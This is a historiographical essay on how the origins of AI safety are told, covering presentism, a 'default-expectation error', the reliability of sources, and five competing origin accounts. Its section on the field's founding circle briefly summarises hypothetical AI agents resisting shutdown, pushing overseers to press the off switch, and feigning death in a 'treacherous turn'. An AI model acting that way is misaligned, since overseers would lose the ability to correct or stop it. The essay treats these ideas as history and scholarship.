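# Presentism and Default-Expectation Errors in the History of AI Safety

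## What AI safety is, and two ways of misreading its past

In 2016 Margaret Boden, a historian of artificial intelligence (AI), wrote that John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, "refused to join" a 1972 meeting on the social effects of AI. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, examined the papers of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the meeting, and found that McCarthy had attended as an expert speaker.

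AI safety is the study of how to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. People who work in the field often explain it through its history, which they tell in several ways. Some say the pioneers of AI ignored the danger, others that a line of prophets foresaw it, and others that a small circle invented the subject around 2000. Each version depends on claims about what people expected of AI decades ago. These claims are easy to get wrong, because people tend to read their own expectations of AI into the past.

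### What the terms mean now

Researchers disagree about how much "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition, under which a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. A study of biased hiring software then belongs as fully as a study of how to control a superintelligence, a machine far beyond human ability. They admit that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, yet often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and catastrophes from future systems as the real subject.

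Official documents tend to use the broad reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has sections on testing systems, on their downstream effects and on loss of control. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report also included deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend. It usually counts as a branch of AI safety, but *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that it should not, because alignment concerns what a system is required to do. Engineers treat that question separately from safety, since a machine can meet every requirement and still hurt someone. The word has also gained other meanings. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*,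 the AI researcher David Krueger separates "intent alignment" (the AI behaves as intended) from "value alignment" (it acts on a person's values), and adds that people have used "alignment" for the whole community that worries about AI destroying humanity.

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and sees it as an attempt to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with problems like self-driving cars crashing. "Alignment" became a name for the problem in late 2014 and spread slowly. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it from an essay in November 2014 to a newsletter in April 2018 and a Wikipedia article in April 2020. Usage is still changing. Krueger quotes a researcher who does "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

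So a search for either term in older texts misses most of what is relevant. Early writing about the dangers of intelligent machines includes Norbert Wiener's "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (1960), Jack Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1966) and Richard Gregory's "Social Implications of Intelligent Machines" (1971). None of those titles contains "AI", "safety" or "alignment". Even "artificial intelligence" goes back only to 1955, and Donald Michie, who worked in Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence, still found the term "not an entirely happy one" in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973).

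Better search terms would not settle the matter, because two careful historians who define AI safety differently could read the same letter and disagree about whether it contains a precursor to the field. In 1971 Michie named lost jobs, damage to the human intellectual self-image and military dangers as possible threats from machine intelligence. All three are AI safety concerns by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but perhaps none of them is if the field's subject is human extinction.

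### Four groups

The cyberneticists worked from the mid-1940s into the 1960s on control and communication in animals and machines. Their central idea was feedback, in which a system senses the result of its last action and corrects the next, as a thermostat does. Wiener, a mathematician, named the subject in a 1948 book. According to the website Information Philosopher, the core group of the first Macy conference, held in March 1946, included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson.

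Symbolic AI researchers tried to build intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, the leading approach from the late 1950s to the 1980s. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Many British researchers, including Michie, called this work machine intelligence.

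The 1990s futurists wrote about where technology was heading, and many of them did no AI research. The main group was the Extropians, a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The Extropians regularly discussed superintelligence on their mailing list, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted.

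Early alignment writers, from about 2000 to 2014, made the behaviour of a future superintelligence a research subject of its own. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. The name "alignment writers" came later. For most of those years Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI", and Bostrom used the term "the control problem".

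### Presentism and the default-expectation error

Presentism is reading or judging the past through the concepts, concerns or knowledge of the present. For example, one contributor to the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* traces the idea of the alignment problem back at least to Wiener in the 1960s. Wiener was writing about automation, and the problem got its present name some fifty years later. His concerns may well resemble the alignment problem, and historians dispute whether this kind of reading is always a mistake, but the contributor is still describing Wiener's work with a category that came later.

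A default expectation is what a person expects of AI if nobody takes special measures: when it will arrive, how it will be built, and how it will treat people. The default-expectation error is mistaking the default expectation of one's own time or circle for that of an earlier one. (This label is descriptive; historians have no established term for the error.) Suppose a critic in 2026, who expects AI to match human beings within a few years, asks why researchers in 2011 were so relaxed about an emergency so close. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked some of them, at a conference that year, when human-level machine intelligence would arrive if no global catastrophe prevented it. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050. The critic is wrong about what most of them believed, and that is a factual mistake whatever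 one thinks of presentism in general.

A default expectation is about what will happen if nobody takes special measures. Someone who wrote in 1965 that thinking machines would serve mankind may have meant that they would do so on their own, or that engineers would make sure of it. Only the first is a default expectation of friendly AI, and it is often unclear from a short remark which the writer meant.

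A default expectation has three parts, and a person can share one with the present day while differing on the others.

Timing is when AI arrives. The 2011 answers show how much it can matter, since a slow start is justified if the danger is forty years away but not if it is four.

Design is how people build an AI system. If machine intelligence comes from describing intelligence precisely, as McCarthy and colleagues conjectured, it is natural to picture a machine that its makers understand. Krueger, by contrast, says that developers train present systems by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats, rather than programming goals into them. A reader thinking of trained systems can find an old remark about safe machines foolish, even though it was reasonable for the kind of machine its author had in mind.

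Disposition is whether AI turns out friendly, hostile or indifferent to people. An indifferent machine pursues an aim that has nothing to do with people, and it may do great harm without ill will. Many people had no expectation about AI's disposition. Krueger recalls that when the term "alignment" came into use, many AI researchers thought it silly to talk about AI systems having goals of their own. Saying that such people expected friendly AI is a misreading.

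Readers can project either fear or complacency onto the past. A reader who fears extinction may take Good's 1966 paper for a warning because it raises the possibility of the human race becoming redundant, though Powell observes that its main concern is research that might help bring about an ultraintelligent machine. Anyone who now regards machine takeover as science fiction will tend to assume that sober engineers in 1970 did too. Powell finds that histories still describe the machine intelligence researchers of the 1970s as dismissive of the harm their work might do, with the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum as the lone dissenter.

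### How far to trust each kind of evidence

The most trustworthy evidence of what people expected at a given time is private papers from that time, followed in order by publications from that time, polls, later interviews, memoirs and retellings. The ranking is different for other questions. For example, a poll is better evidence than any letter of how common a view was. The quality of the source also matters, so a good interview is worth more than a bad poll.

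Private papers (letters, drafts, minutes) come first because their writers did not know how things would turn out and were seldom writing for the public. They can show plans changing and doubts that never reached print. But they are not always candid. Much of what survives about the 1972 meeting is correspondence with a foundation that Michie wanted money from. Survival also depends on luck, so gaps prove little. Inferring that people did not hold a belief because no record of it is known is an argument from silence, and it is only as good as the reasons for thinking a record would have been made and kept.

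Publications have firm dates, and they show what an author was willing to defend in front of colleagues and what others at the time could have read. They can't show what the author kept back, and an author's purpose in writing affects what appears in them. The Dartmouth proposal was a request for funds, so some of its confidence is typical of such requests.

Polls are the only one of the six that can show what a group thought, and only if we know who answered. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey was anonymous and on paper, and 35 people responded, or 41% of those asked. They had all chosen to attend a conference on machine intelligence, so the 2050 median may not hold for AI researchers at large. Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, but Müller and Bostrom note that the published description of them is one sentence long. No poll can show why people answered as they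 did, and the pollster chooses the questions.

Later interviews can bring out motives and circumstances that nobody wrote down, and the interviewer can press for details. But they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, once an outcome is known, how predictable it was or how far one predicted it. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) was recorded 52 years after the Dartmouth proposal. Its introduction credits McCarthy with coining "artificial intelligence" in that proposal. Readers can check this claim against the document in a way that isn't possible for a recollection of a private hope or fear from the 1950s.

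Memoirs and informal recollections have the same weakness, with no interviewer to challenge them. The origin of the word "alignment" shows how quickly memory becomes unreliable. In *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested the term to MIRI in 2014. Another contributor asked Russell in person and reports that Russell denied coining it. They disagree about an event from their own careers. MIRI's drafts still had "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay on the subject, *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), is dated 14 November, between those two dates. These documents place the change at MIRI within a period of four weeks, but they don't show who first suggested the word to whom.

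Retellings come last. A good one leads the reader to documents and compares them, but on its own it is mainly evidence about the time it was written. When *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", it shows what some researchers in 2025 took their origins to be. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reaches further back, to technology ethics and safety engineering, and dates the field's formalization to the mid-2010s. Powell's article is also a retelling, and it reflects its own time in comparing the 1972 group's interest in distant, human-level machines with researchers today who, in Powell's view, neglect nearer harms. Its correction of Boden is worth accepting because it cites a numbered folder in the Rockefeller archive, where anyone who doubts the correction can look for McCarthy's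 name.

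## Five accounts of where AI safety came from

People who tell the history of AI safety mention many of the same figures, including Butler, Wiener, Good, Minsky, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but disagree about their place in it. They might describe Good as a rare exception among complacent colleagues, as one link in a chain of warnings going back to the 1860s, or as someone whose idea lay unused until about 2000. Evidence can count for or against each of these claims about the past.

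### The pioneers ignored the danger

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known version of this account. The founders of AI thought that machines as intelligent as people were close. One of them, Herbert Simon, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The step from there to machines more intelligent than people is short, because designing machines is intellectual work and a better designer can build a better designer still. Yet Bostrom writes that the founders "mostly did not contemplate the possibility" of such machines, and for the most part did not consider that their work might involve risk. They gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought—to any safety concern". Bostrom finds this astonishing even for an era with low standards in judging new technology.

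The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 makes the charge look fair. McCarthy and colleagues wanted to find out how to make machines "improve themselves", and they thought that one summer might bring a significant advance on this or a similar problem. They did not discuss what might go wrong if they succeeded. (Then again, a request for funds is not where one would look for hazards.)

Bostrom hedges the claims about superhuman machines and about risk, but not the remark about lip service. That remark is the easiest part to quote and the hardest to defend, because an endnote to the same passage names four exceptions. Wiener had qualms, and Bostrom quotes his 1960 warning about giving a machine a purpose other than the one we really want. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin described worries about superintelligent AI in an interview published in a 1979 history of the field. Good was writing about the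 risks by 1970 and wanted an association to deal with them. Minsky was writing about many of the key worries by 1984. The next endnote only gives references on why people should assess dangerous technologies before they become feasible.

Whether the exceptions refute the claim depends on who counts as a pioneer. Minsky is the only one of the four who signed the Dartmouth proposal, and the endnote's date for him, 1984, is 29 years later. The endnote therefore lists no exceptions if "the pioneers" means the Dartmouth group in its first fifteen years, but "no lip service" is false if the term covers everyone who wrote seriously about thinking machines before 1980.

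The pioneers' apparent silence about the danger has several possible explanations. Perhaps they did write about it, and later readers don't know the literature. Perhaps they knew they were further from success than their public forecasts implied, and saw nothing to worry about yet. Or perhaps the danger is counterintuitive, and people took decades to see it. Only the last explanation fits Bostrom's account, in which the pioneers used up their powers of speculation on human-level machines and had none left for what would follow. For his account to hold, the pioneers must have published no warnings, believed their own short forecasts, and had in mind a kind of machine that would in fact have been dangerous.

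### A line of warnings from Butler to the present

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), compiled a thirteen-entry timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. It runs from 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler called for the destruction of all machines before they became our masters, to 1993, when the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. Every decade from the 1940s to the 1990s has at least one entry. Muehlhauser concludes that the ideas changed gradually "as they passed from mind to mind", rather than coming from a few great men.

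The case for this account is that many of the field's central ideas appeared early. By 1970 Good had explained why switching off the power might not work. Muehlhauser read through the old literature and reported finding no good idea in it that was new to him. If the field's present ideas all existed by 1993, it is hard to argue that anyone invented them in 2000.

The timeline has weaknesses as a work of history, and readers pointed out some of them at once. Muehlhauser chose entries for their novelty and left out anything that dealt only with whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. A list made this way can show that an idea existed, but not how many people held it. One reader complained that Muehlhauser had cherry-picked by leaving out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, and the reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until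 it becomes popular. Both were arguing from a lack of recorded criticism, which could not settle the matter. Another reader proposed adding the 1984 film *The Terminator*, as the thing most people think of when they hear about AI risk. Muehlhauser could think of no important new idea in it and left it out. This is reasonable for a list of firsts, but a history of what people feared would probably have to include the film.

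Muehlhauser's labels are a bigger problem. *With Folded Hands*, a 1947 novelette by Jack Williamson, is about machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. They interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Muehlhauser files it under "perverse instantiation", a term from Bostrom's then-forthcoming *Superintelligence*. He files a 1977 novel about a computer worm that fakes its own death under "the treacherous turn", from the same book. This is precursor reading, which treats an earlier author as an early contributor to a later project that the author did not know. Likewise, Muehlhauser says von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. This judges von Neumann's lectures on self-reproducing automata by how close they came to something Good wrote later.

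The timeline also doesn't show that later authors got their ideas from earlier ones. Six of the thirteen entries have an "also see" note pointing to other works, some of them much later ones by Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but such a note is not evidence that the later author had read the earlier one. Muehlhauser himself told a reader that the history could help predict "how often people independently come to conclusions about AI risk".

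Wiener's case suggests that rediscovery happened. The timeline has no entry for Wiener, though Bostrom's endnote puts Wiener first. A contributor to LessWrong, the online forum where much of the modern discussion took place, wrote in *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* of being "struck by the strong overlap" between the 1960 paper and the forum's themes. Someone struck by the overlap has probably not thought of Wiener as the source of those themes. Popular accounts overlook this possibility. Pessimists Archive's *The original AI doomer* asserts that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" today's, and treats cybernetics as Wiener's name for AI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* moves from Wiener's essay to claiming that existential risk is inherent in how people conceive of AI, without discussing who read the essay in between.

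Burden et al. (2023) give a more academic version in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They say that thought on the subject was "extremely speculative" until the turn of the millennium and then became rigorous. In their account, people have always feared that their creations would turn on them, as in *Frankenstein*, and the alignment problem is "a refinement of these concerns adapted to modern technology". They say that the early speculation profoundly influenced later thinkers, and they give at least one definite link, since Vinge's 1993 essay draws heavily on Good. But their evidence for the speculative stage includes Turing's admission, in 1950, of having "no very convincing arguments" to offer, which was about whether machines could think, not whether they would be dangerous. Muehlhauser left Turing's 1950 paper out of the timeline for this reason.

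Warnings form a line in the full sense only if the writers feared roughly the same thing and the later ones learned it from the earlier. If they didn't learn it from each other, the similarity of their warnings might still mean that the danger is real enough for people to keep noticing it. It might also mean, as the mention of *Frankenstein* suggests, that people are prone to this fear whatever the machine.

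### A small circle founded the field around 2000

Insiders often explain the field's origin in one sentence. *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, an October 2025 LessWrong post, says that "AI Safety is an area that emerged from the rat/EA communities" and credits those communities with "the first significant efforts to build this field". "Rat" is short for rationalist. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community to improve how people reason, and effective altruists (EA) try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

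Burden et al.'s history of the 2000s is mainly about Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In their view, writers changed their method in this decade. They began to model an advanced AI as a rational agent, one that picks whichever action has the highest expected value by the measure its makers gave it, and then worked out what such an agent would do. For example, an agent that values only paperclips has a reason to stop people switching it off, because if they did, there would be fewer paperclips. Steve Omohundro argued more generally that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

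Later work on the off switch shows what the method added. If the makers assign too low a value to shutdown, the machine will resist it, and if they assign too high a value, the machine will try to get its overseers to press the button. If they set the value so that the machine is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Good had already warned that pulling the plug would not be simple, but stated this way, the difficulty is one that researchers can work on and perhaps solve. That is the best reason for saying that the field began with this circle, although the fear is older.

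Journalists have often told the story through its leading figures or the community they built. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) profiles Bostrom, starting with *Superintelligence*'s unlikely success as a bestseller. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside the universities, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

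The year 2000 is a less secure starting date for AI safety than it looks, because people chose it in retrospect. The Singularity Institute was founded that year to build a safe superintelligence, which it believed could do enormous good. It turned from speeding AI up to dealing with the dangers only later, and Burden and colleagues say it is not clear exactly when.

Whether the account is true also depends on what "AI safety" means. It is almost certainly false on the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, because people were trying to prevent harm from automated systems long before 2000. It is plausible on a narrow definition, as the study of how to keep a superintelligence from destroying us, provided that earlier efforts left no organisation or body of research for the founders to take over. The founders could still have had predecessors. Burden and colleagues hold both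 this account and the one about a line of warnings, and the two are compatible because a small group can found a field on inherited ideas.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, accept much of this story but give more of the credit to money and organisation. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, which has grown since the early 2000s out of effective altruism, longtermism (a view that gives great moral weight to the far future) and the study of existential risk. The community sustains itself through forecasting, research, prize competitions, and recruitment through web forums and careers advice. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. In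 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to the community's causes through the FTX Future Fund.

This account explains the field's size and influence better than its origin. The Future Fund started 22 years after the Singularity Institute and collapsed within the year, when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community is "still going strong". To explain the field's beginning, they would have to show that early money led people to take up the ideas, rather than that people who already had the ideas looked for money. But their work may help explain why the founding story is so popular. If newcomers learn the subject from the community's forums and books, they probably learn its history there too.

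### The field descends from transhumanism and eugenics

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a paper on where the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from. AGI is, roughly, a machine that can do any intellectual task. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that "the normative framework that motivates much of this goal" has its roots in eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the term while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics in the twenty-first century.

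The argument rests on personal connections as well as shared ideas. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. The early eugenicists wanted to breed better people. From the later twentieth century, others hoped to engineer them through genetic technology and the choices of individual parents, which Gebru and Torres call a second wave of eugenics. Transhumanists then extended the hope to machines and to minds that are no longer human. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he and Yudkowsky both posted to the Extropians' mailing list. The closing chapter of *Superintelligence* mentions promoting "biological cognitive enhancement" among the things that might improve humanity's prospects.

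This is strictly an account of the ambition to build AGI. AI safety comes into it because the organisations with that ambition promise that their AGI will be safe. Jaiswal (2025) puts "safe" in quotation marks in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Using the paper as a history of AI safety requires the further claim that the people who worry about AGI are largely the same people who want it. That is true of the early Singularity Institute, but not of Wiener.

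The dates also raise an objection to Gebru and Torres's account. McCarthy and colleagues were pursuing human-level machine intelligence in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, and nothing in their proposal depends on improving the human race. But Gebru and Torres have a good reply, based on evidence Bostrom provides. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher of the older generation, complained that concern for respectability had led colleagues to give up on human-level intelligence and settle for aids to human thought. If the profession had largely dropped the goal by the 1990s, someone else must have kept pursuing it, and the transhumanists are likely candidates.

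Critics have mostly disputed the grouping of the TESCREAL ideologies, not the claim about eugenics. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label can be useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and the investor Marc Andreessen wants it to go faster, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to shape the future. Brennan compares this with Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects to treating everyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all, since many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. This is a fair point about people now, but it is a weaker objection to a claim about origins, because a field can descend from a movement that most of its members never joined.

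James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They were still arguing the case in July 2025, in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*. "Conspiracy" seems the wrong word, as nobody hid the links between these groups. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to the critics and traces their talk of millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Whether or not that genealogy is right, a genealogy proves little by itself. Gebru and Torres would not think their argument refuted if its vocabulary came from theologians, and a safety researcher can likewise say that a link to Huxley does not refute the case for AI safety.

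The claimed descent from eugenics to AI safety depends on two links. The link between transhumanists and the early alignment writers is easy to document, since some of them were the same people. The link between eugenics and transhumanism needs more evidence than Huxley and a shared hope of better humans, because eugenics became notorious for using state power to control who could have children. Gebru and Torres have to show that something objectionable survived the move from coercion to individual choice and went on to influence how people work on AI.

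### The establishment raised the dangers and then postponed acting

Powell agrees with Bostrom that the pioneers behaved badly, but for almost the opposite reason. She argues that leading researchers started the discussion of social responsibility themselves, named specific dangers, and then put off doing anything until machines were more capable. Her main evidence is the 1972 meeting on Lake Como that McCarthy turned out to have attended. She calls the participants' claim that it was "too early" to speculate disingenuous, and attributes it partly to threats to their funding and partly to their own confident speculation about what AI would achieve.

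Powell uses "establishment" as the sociologist James Fleck did in 1982, to mean a set of interconnected researchers with enough in common to count as a community. Powell argues that these researchers' worries were easy to miss because of who wrote the histories. Insiders such as Pamela McCorduck (1979) and Daniel Crevier (1993) celebrated the pioneers. Later scholars reacted against these histories by studying the critics, above all Weizenbaum. Neither approach encouraged anyone to look for pioneers who were also critics. Yet Minsky and Simon both contributed to a 1964 book on computing's effects on society, early enough to bear on Bostrom's remark about lip service.

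People can raise a danger without taking it seriously, so Bostrom could accept all of Powell's evidence and withdraw only the remark. Powell makes the more serious charge, that people saw a problem and ignored it, but this is also harder to prove. A researcher who expected human-level machines to be fifty years away could sincerely have thought 1972 too early for restrictions. To justify the word "disingenuous", Powell has to show what the participants privately believed, or at least that what they said changed with their interests, and letters are the right place to look for that. Ten men at one meeting are also a small sample of an establishment. Hindsight may affect the verdict too. Powell observes that many of the group's predictions came true, but that the harms came from neural networks, a method the group had not considered.

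### Where the accounts disagree

The clearest factual dispute is whether the pioneers saw a danger. Bostrom says that for the most part they did not, and Powell says that several leading ones did. A single clear warning from inside the field would refute Bostrom's "no lip service", but refuting his "for the most part" would take many. Muehlhauser's timeline is of limited help, because four of its thirteen entries start from a play, a novelette or a novel, and most of the other authors were not AI researchers.

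If the pioneers did see a danger, it may not have been the one Bostrom has in mind. Butler imagined machines overtaking us "in the course of ages". Michie's early plans for the 1972 meeting named unemployment and military dangers, whereas *Superintelligence* is about a machine that could end human history. Someone can worry about the earlier dangers without ever thinking of the last. In that case Bostrom and Powell could both be right, and the history from Butler to the present would be several shorter histories of different worries.

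Muehlhauser's account and Gebru and Torres's account depend most on ideas having passed from one group to the next. Resemblance is poor evidence of this. Citations, letters and shared membership are better evidence, and so far they support a link from the Extropians to the early alignment writers much more strongly than any link from cybernetics to a later group. The founding story is compatible with ideas having been passed on or not, though it becomes less impressive the more earlier work the founders had read.

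How harshly to judge each group depends on what it expected to happen by default. Burden et al. report that Yudkowsky's "default scenario" in the early 2000s was an AI that improves itself very quickly and gains "nearly absolute physical power over our world". A group that postponed the question in 1972 looks reckless to anyone who shares that expectation, but waiting was defensible if its members expected decades of slow progress.

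## When reading the past through present ideas is an error

Asking what a group expected of AI by default means trying to see AI as that group saw it. Historians and philosophers of science have argued for almost a century about how far this is possible and when it is a mistake to use present ideas instead.

### The case against presentism

The argument began with British political history, when the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931) attacked historians who told English history as a story of progress towards the present, with Protestants and Whigs (the party that had fought for the powers of parliament) as its heroes. Such historians look for and find things in the past that resemble the present. Magna Carta, for example, looks like an early step towards modern liberty until a specialist shows that it was a feudal document with quite different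 implications from those we had assumed. Butterfield thought historians should destroy such analogies, and that anyone who goes "to hunt for the present in the past" will misunderstand much of what they find.

"Whig history" became a term of abuse. According to the historian Michael Gordin, whom Hasok Chang (2020) quotes in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, there is no surer way to dismiss a paper in the history of science than to expose its Whiggish elements. (Butterfield later wrote rather Whiggish books himself, including one on the origins of modern science.)

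Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, made a similar complaint about the study of great books. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), he argued that readers expect the author of a classic text to have had a view on every big question, and that this expectation leads them to find one. He called the results mythologies. Readers create a mythology of doctrines when they build a few scattered remarks into a theory, and a mythology of prolepsis when they confuse what a text came to mean to later people with what its author was doing. Skinner points out that Locke could hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley's metaphysics, since Berkeley wrote after him.

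This is based on a rule against describing people as doing something if they could not have understood the description. The rule is less strict than it sounds. Wiener could easily have understood the statement that he was warning people about machines with the wrong purpose, but not the statement that he was an early contributor to AI safety, because that field did not exist yet.

Skinner also denied that there are perennial problems, which thinkers of every age take up. If he is right, Butler, Wiener and Bostrom did not all work on one problem of controlling our creations, and a history that treats them as if they did rests on a false premise. Scholars still dispute his claim. Blau's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* has thirteen chapters on Skinner's approach and its uses, followed by a rejoinder from Skinner.

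*A Vital Rationalist*, a selection of the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem's writings, includes a fierce attack on historians who look for precursors. But Canguilhem also defended the historian's right to judge how good old science was, a practice Butterfield's followers tend to distrust.

### The case for some of it

David Hull (1979), in *In Defense of Presentism*, replied that historians cannot work without present knowledge. All their evidence exists in the present, and so do their readers. A historian can use modern astronomy to date a document that mentions an eclipse, even if its author did not know what causes eclipses. Present knowledge also helps historians see what needs explaining. If Darwin had written that snow is black, a historian would look for an explanation rather than just record it as one of his beliefs, because snow was white in Darwin's day too. Aristotle was a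 good observer who seems to have dissected many animals, so where one of his descriptions is badly wrong, he may have been passing on someone else's report.

Hull adds that historians need to know what their readers are likely to get wrong. Darwin once commented on three-to-one ratios in inheritance. A reader who knows modern genetics will conclude that he had nearly discovered Mendel's laws, and a historian needs some knowledge of genetics to explain why he hadn't. Similarly, a historian who had never heard of alignment could not warn readers against reading it into everything Wiener wrote.

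But Hull does not defend everything. It is a mistake to think that Darwin's word "gemmule" meant what geneticists now mean by "gene", and nothing could distort a history more than assuming that people in the past saw the empirical world as we do. The default-expectation error is an assumption of this kind, so a defender of presentism has as much reason to avoid it as Butterfield had. Hull's remedy is for historians to get very clear about their own views first, so that they notice when those views are colouring what they read. (Hull reports two common responses to the paper: that no historian has ever held the principles it criticises, and that every right-thinking historian does.)

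*Why I Am a Presentist* (Oreskes, 2013) starts from geology. Geologists interpret the unobservable past through processes they can watch today, and few of them find this controversial. *In Defense of Presentism* (Armitage, 2022) describes how Oreskes extends the idea to human affairs. One version of this idea holds that past and present are alike enough for the same explanations to work in both. Armitage doubts this for human beliefs, even over a few generations.

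The doubt matters for AI because people in 1960 didn't necessarily believe what people believe now about the danger, even if the danger itself was the same. It would have been the same if it follows from the nature of goal-seeking machines, just as rivers wore away rock in the same way then. Armitage also cites the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who finds that the present colours our memories slightly but the futures we imagine thoroughly. Anyone who pictured a thinking machine in 1965 presumably pictured something like the computers of the time.

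Chang goes further than Hull and says that presentism is inevitable, writing that "like funerals, history-writing is for the living." Historians can choose only which kind to practise. One kind is Whig history, which rests on the assumption that present science is better than past science. Chang mostly prefers "loser's history", the search for good ideas that scientists have since dropped. A Whig historian of AI safety would judge early writers by how close they came to *Superintelligence*, whereas a historian following Chang would look for worries of theirs that the field has forgotten. One candidate is Michie's worry about damage to the human intellectual self-image.

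### Four things called presentism

Part of the dispute over presentism comes from using the word for several practices. In 2022 the historian James Sweet denounced presentism as a threat to the discipline, and some people called for his resignation. By the following January the profession had returned to normal. An essay from the Stanford Humanities Center suggests this was because Sweet, his defenders and his critics had mostly agreed all along.

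Armitage counts five meanings of "presentism" among historians and discusses eight more from Oreskes and from Laurent Loison, a historian of biology. Loison's 2016 classification, as Armitage and Chang describe it, has four common forms. Historians may use present science to understand what earlier scientists were observing, translate old ideas into present terms, trace how the past produced the present, or use a current theory to explain the limits of an old one. Loison recommends a fifth form, which uses the complexity of the past to make people less sure of the present. This form builds on Canguilhem, although he opposed the search for precursors.

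A simpler division is enough for the history of AI safety: choosing a topic because it matters now, describing the past in present terms, explaining the past by its outcome, and judging the past by present standards.

Both sides accept choosing a topic because it matters now. Leopold von Ranke, often called the founder of modern historical research, asked whether anyone would study history without the impulse of the present. People look for early warnings about AI because they are worried about it. There is nothing wrong with that, but it affects which texts they choose to read.

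Both sides also accept describing the past in present terms, as long as the writer explains the differences. Hull sees no harm in calling Aristotle a biologist, although Lamarck coined the word in 1802. A writer can use the modern term with a warning or the old term with an explanation, and the reader learns the same thing. Chang's example is a plaque in Leeds that calls Joseph Priestley the "discoverer of oxygen". Priestley would have objected that he had discovered dephlogisticated air, a name from the theory that Lavoisier's chemistry replaced. Chang still finds the plaque useful because it corrects people who give Lavoisier all the credit.

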